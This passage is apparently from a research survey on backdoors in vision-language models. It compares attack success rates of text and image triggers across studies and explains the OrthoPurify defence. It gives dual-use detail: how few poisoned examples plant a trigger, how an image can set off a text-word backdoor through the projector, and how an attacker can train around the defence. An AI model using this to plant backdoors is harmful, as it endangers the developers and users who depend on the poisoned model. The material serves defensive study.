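The backdoor therefore carried over well in most cases, which suggests that the models had learned the disagreement itself, not just particular words or traces of picture editing. But they had not learned a general rule about false questions. A backdoor trained on colours rarely responded to mismatched objects, and vice versa, with ASRs from 0.8% to 20.8%.

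Backdoors trained on altered pictures transferred to altered questions better than the reverse. For objects, the attack success rate was often higher on altered questions than on the altered pictures used in training. Altered questions may be an easier test, since changing "cat" to "dog" is unambiguous, while an edited picture can leave some doubt.

*Under the Skin* (2026) describes how an image can set off a backdoor whose trigger is a word. The mismatch results above do not show this, because a mismatch always involves both inputs. The projector places image features in the same space as word embeddings, so an attacker who knows of a text backdoor can search for an image pattern whose features resemble the trigger word's embedding. This works even if nobody has tampered with the image encoder.

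### Why the results differ between models

Zhong and colleagues also tested ordinary triggers. A special word worked every time on all four models, and a blended picture worked at least 97.7% of the time. A white patch at random positions worked 87% to 90% of the time on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision but no more than 3% on LLaVA. They suggest that more powerful models detect smaller visual changes. But on Qwen2-VL-7B, the patch worked about 80% of the time when they trained and tested the model on VQAv2, and less than 1% of the time on GQA. The model was the same in both cases, so its power can't explain this difference. The patch was probably close to the limit of what the model could learn from this amount of training.

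Results for LLaVA-1.5-7B vary just as widely between studies. The last row comes from Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, who planted backdoors in order to remove them:

| Study | Poisoned examples | Poisoning rate | Part trained | Patch | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BackdoorVLM*, refusals | 200 | 1% | Language model and projector | Noise, random position | 0% |
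| | 1,000 | 5% | Language model and projector | Noise, random position | 99.0% |
| Zhong and colleagues | 250 | 5% | Small added parts (LoRA) | White, random position | 0.2% to 3.0% |
| Yang and colleagues, captions | About 300 | 10% | Projector | Noise, fixed position | 99.4% |

LLaVA can evidently learn a patch trigger from about 300 examples. The studies differ in too many ways to show why it failed with 200 or 250. A fixed position alone does not explain the difference, because Zhong and colleagues' patch did no better in a fixed corner.

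With small datasets, image triggers can even work better than text triggers. When Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on 1,000 clean examples and 50 poisoned ones, the ASR was 98.7% for altered objects in pictures but only 47.2% for altered objects in questions. With 5,000 clean examples and still 50 poisoned ones, the ASR for questions rose to 94.9%. More clean data made the backdoor stronger, as in Clarke and colleagues' experiments, although it also meant more training steps.

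These experiments show only that a few hundred poisoned examples train a vision-language model to respond to a rare word more reliably than to a small patch. This is a practical advantage for an attacker who poisons instruction data, but it is weaker evidence that models are more vulnerable through text in general, because the strength of a word and a patch cannot be measured on a common scale. A rare word has its own embedding or a distinctive sequence of them, while a patch 30 pixels wide changes less than 1% of a typical photograph. Freezing the encoder adds to the imbalance, since training can then adapt the language model to the trigger word but cannot make the encoder more sensitive to the patch. An attacker who controls the encoder does not have this limitation, as BadVision shows.

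It is also unclear how far the numbers apply to larger training runs. These studies fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and about 20,000 examples, while one of LLaVA's instruction datasets has 158,000.

### Removing hijacked directions

Yang and colleagues propose OrthoPurify, a method for repairing models fine-tuned on poisoned data. It needs the weights from before and after that fine-tuning, plus 64 clean examples. The method subtracts the earlier weights from the later ones to get the change, $\Delta W$, then uses singular value decomposition to split this change into perpendicular directions ranked by size.

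The defender then fine-tunes the original weights for eight steps on the clean examples and breaks down that change in the same way. When Yang and colleagues compared the main directions of the two changes, most were within 30° of each other, but at least one in each backdoored model was more than 70° away from anything in the clean change. They call such directions hijacked, because the poisoned training seems to have used them for the backdoor instead of the task. OrthoPurify collects every direction more than 50° away as the columns of a matrix $D$ and removes them:

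$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{suspect}} - \Delta W\, D D^{\top}$$

If one row of $\Delta W$ is $(3, 4)$ and the only hijacked direction is $(0, 1)$, the formula subtracts $(0, 4)$ and leaves a change of $(3, 0)$.

The repair reduced the ASR to zero in all 24 main tests, which covered six attacks, two models and two tasks. It took 46 seconds on one graphics card. Ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 clean examples left the ASR above 83% for five of the six attacks on LLaVA's captions. Removing the same number of randomly chosen directions produced results ranging from complete success to no success, so the choice of directions matters. The repaired models also relearned the backdoor more slowly than pruned ones, though Yang and colleagues' comparison did not include a clean model.

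Clean performance usually stayed about the same or improved, but LLaVA's score on VQAv2 fell from 70.2% to 61.4% after one backdoor was removed. It also fell from 71.0% to 66.9% when the removal method was applied to a model with no backdoor.

An attacker who knows the method can penalise changes outside the clean directions during training. This kept the ASR above 91% at the 50° threshold. Lowering the threshold to 20° brought the ASR back to zero, but reduced the caption score by up to nine points (from about 125 to 117). A defender would have to choose the lower threshold without knowing whether the attacker had used this penalty.

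OrthoPurify also reduced BadVision's ASR from 96.9% to 6.8%, close to a clean model's 2.7%. But a defender using it against BadVision already has the clean encoder's weights and could use those instead. The method is more useful when fine-tuning taught the model something worth keeping. It cannot remove a backdoor from the pretrained weights, because $\Delta W$ contains only the changes made after pretraining. All six attacks in the main tests used image triggers, so it is not yet known whether text triggers also leave a few separate directions.
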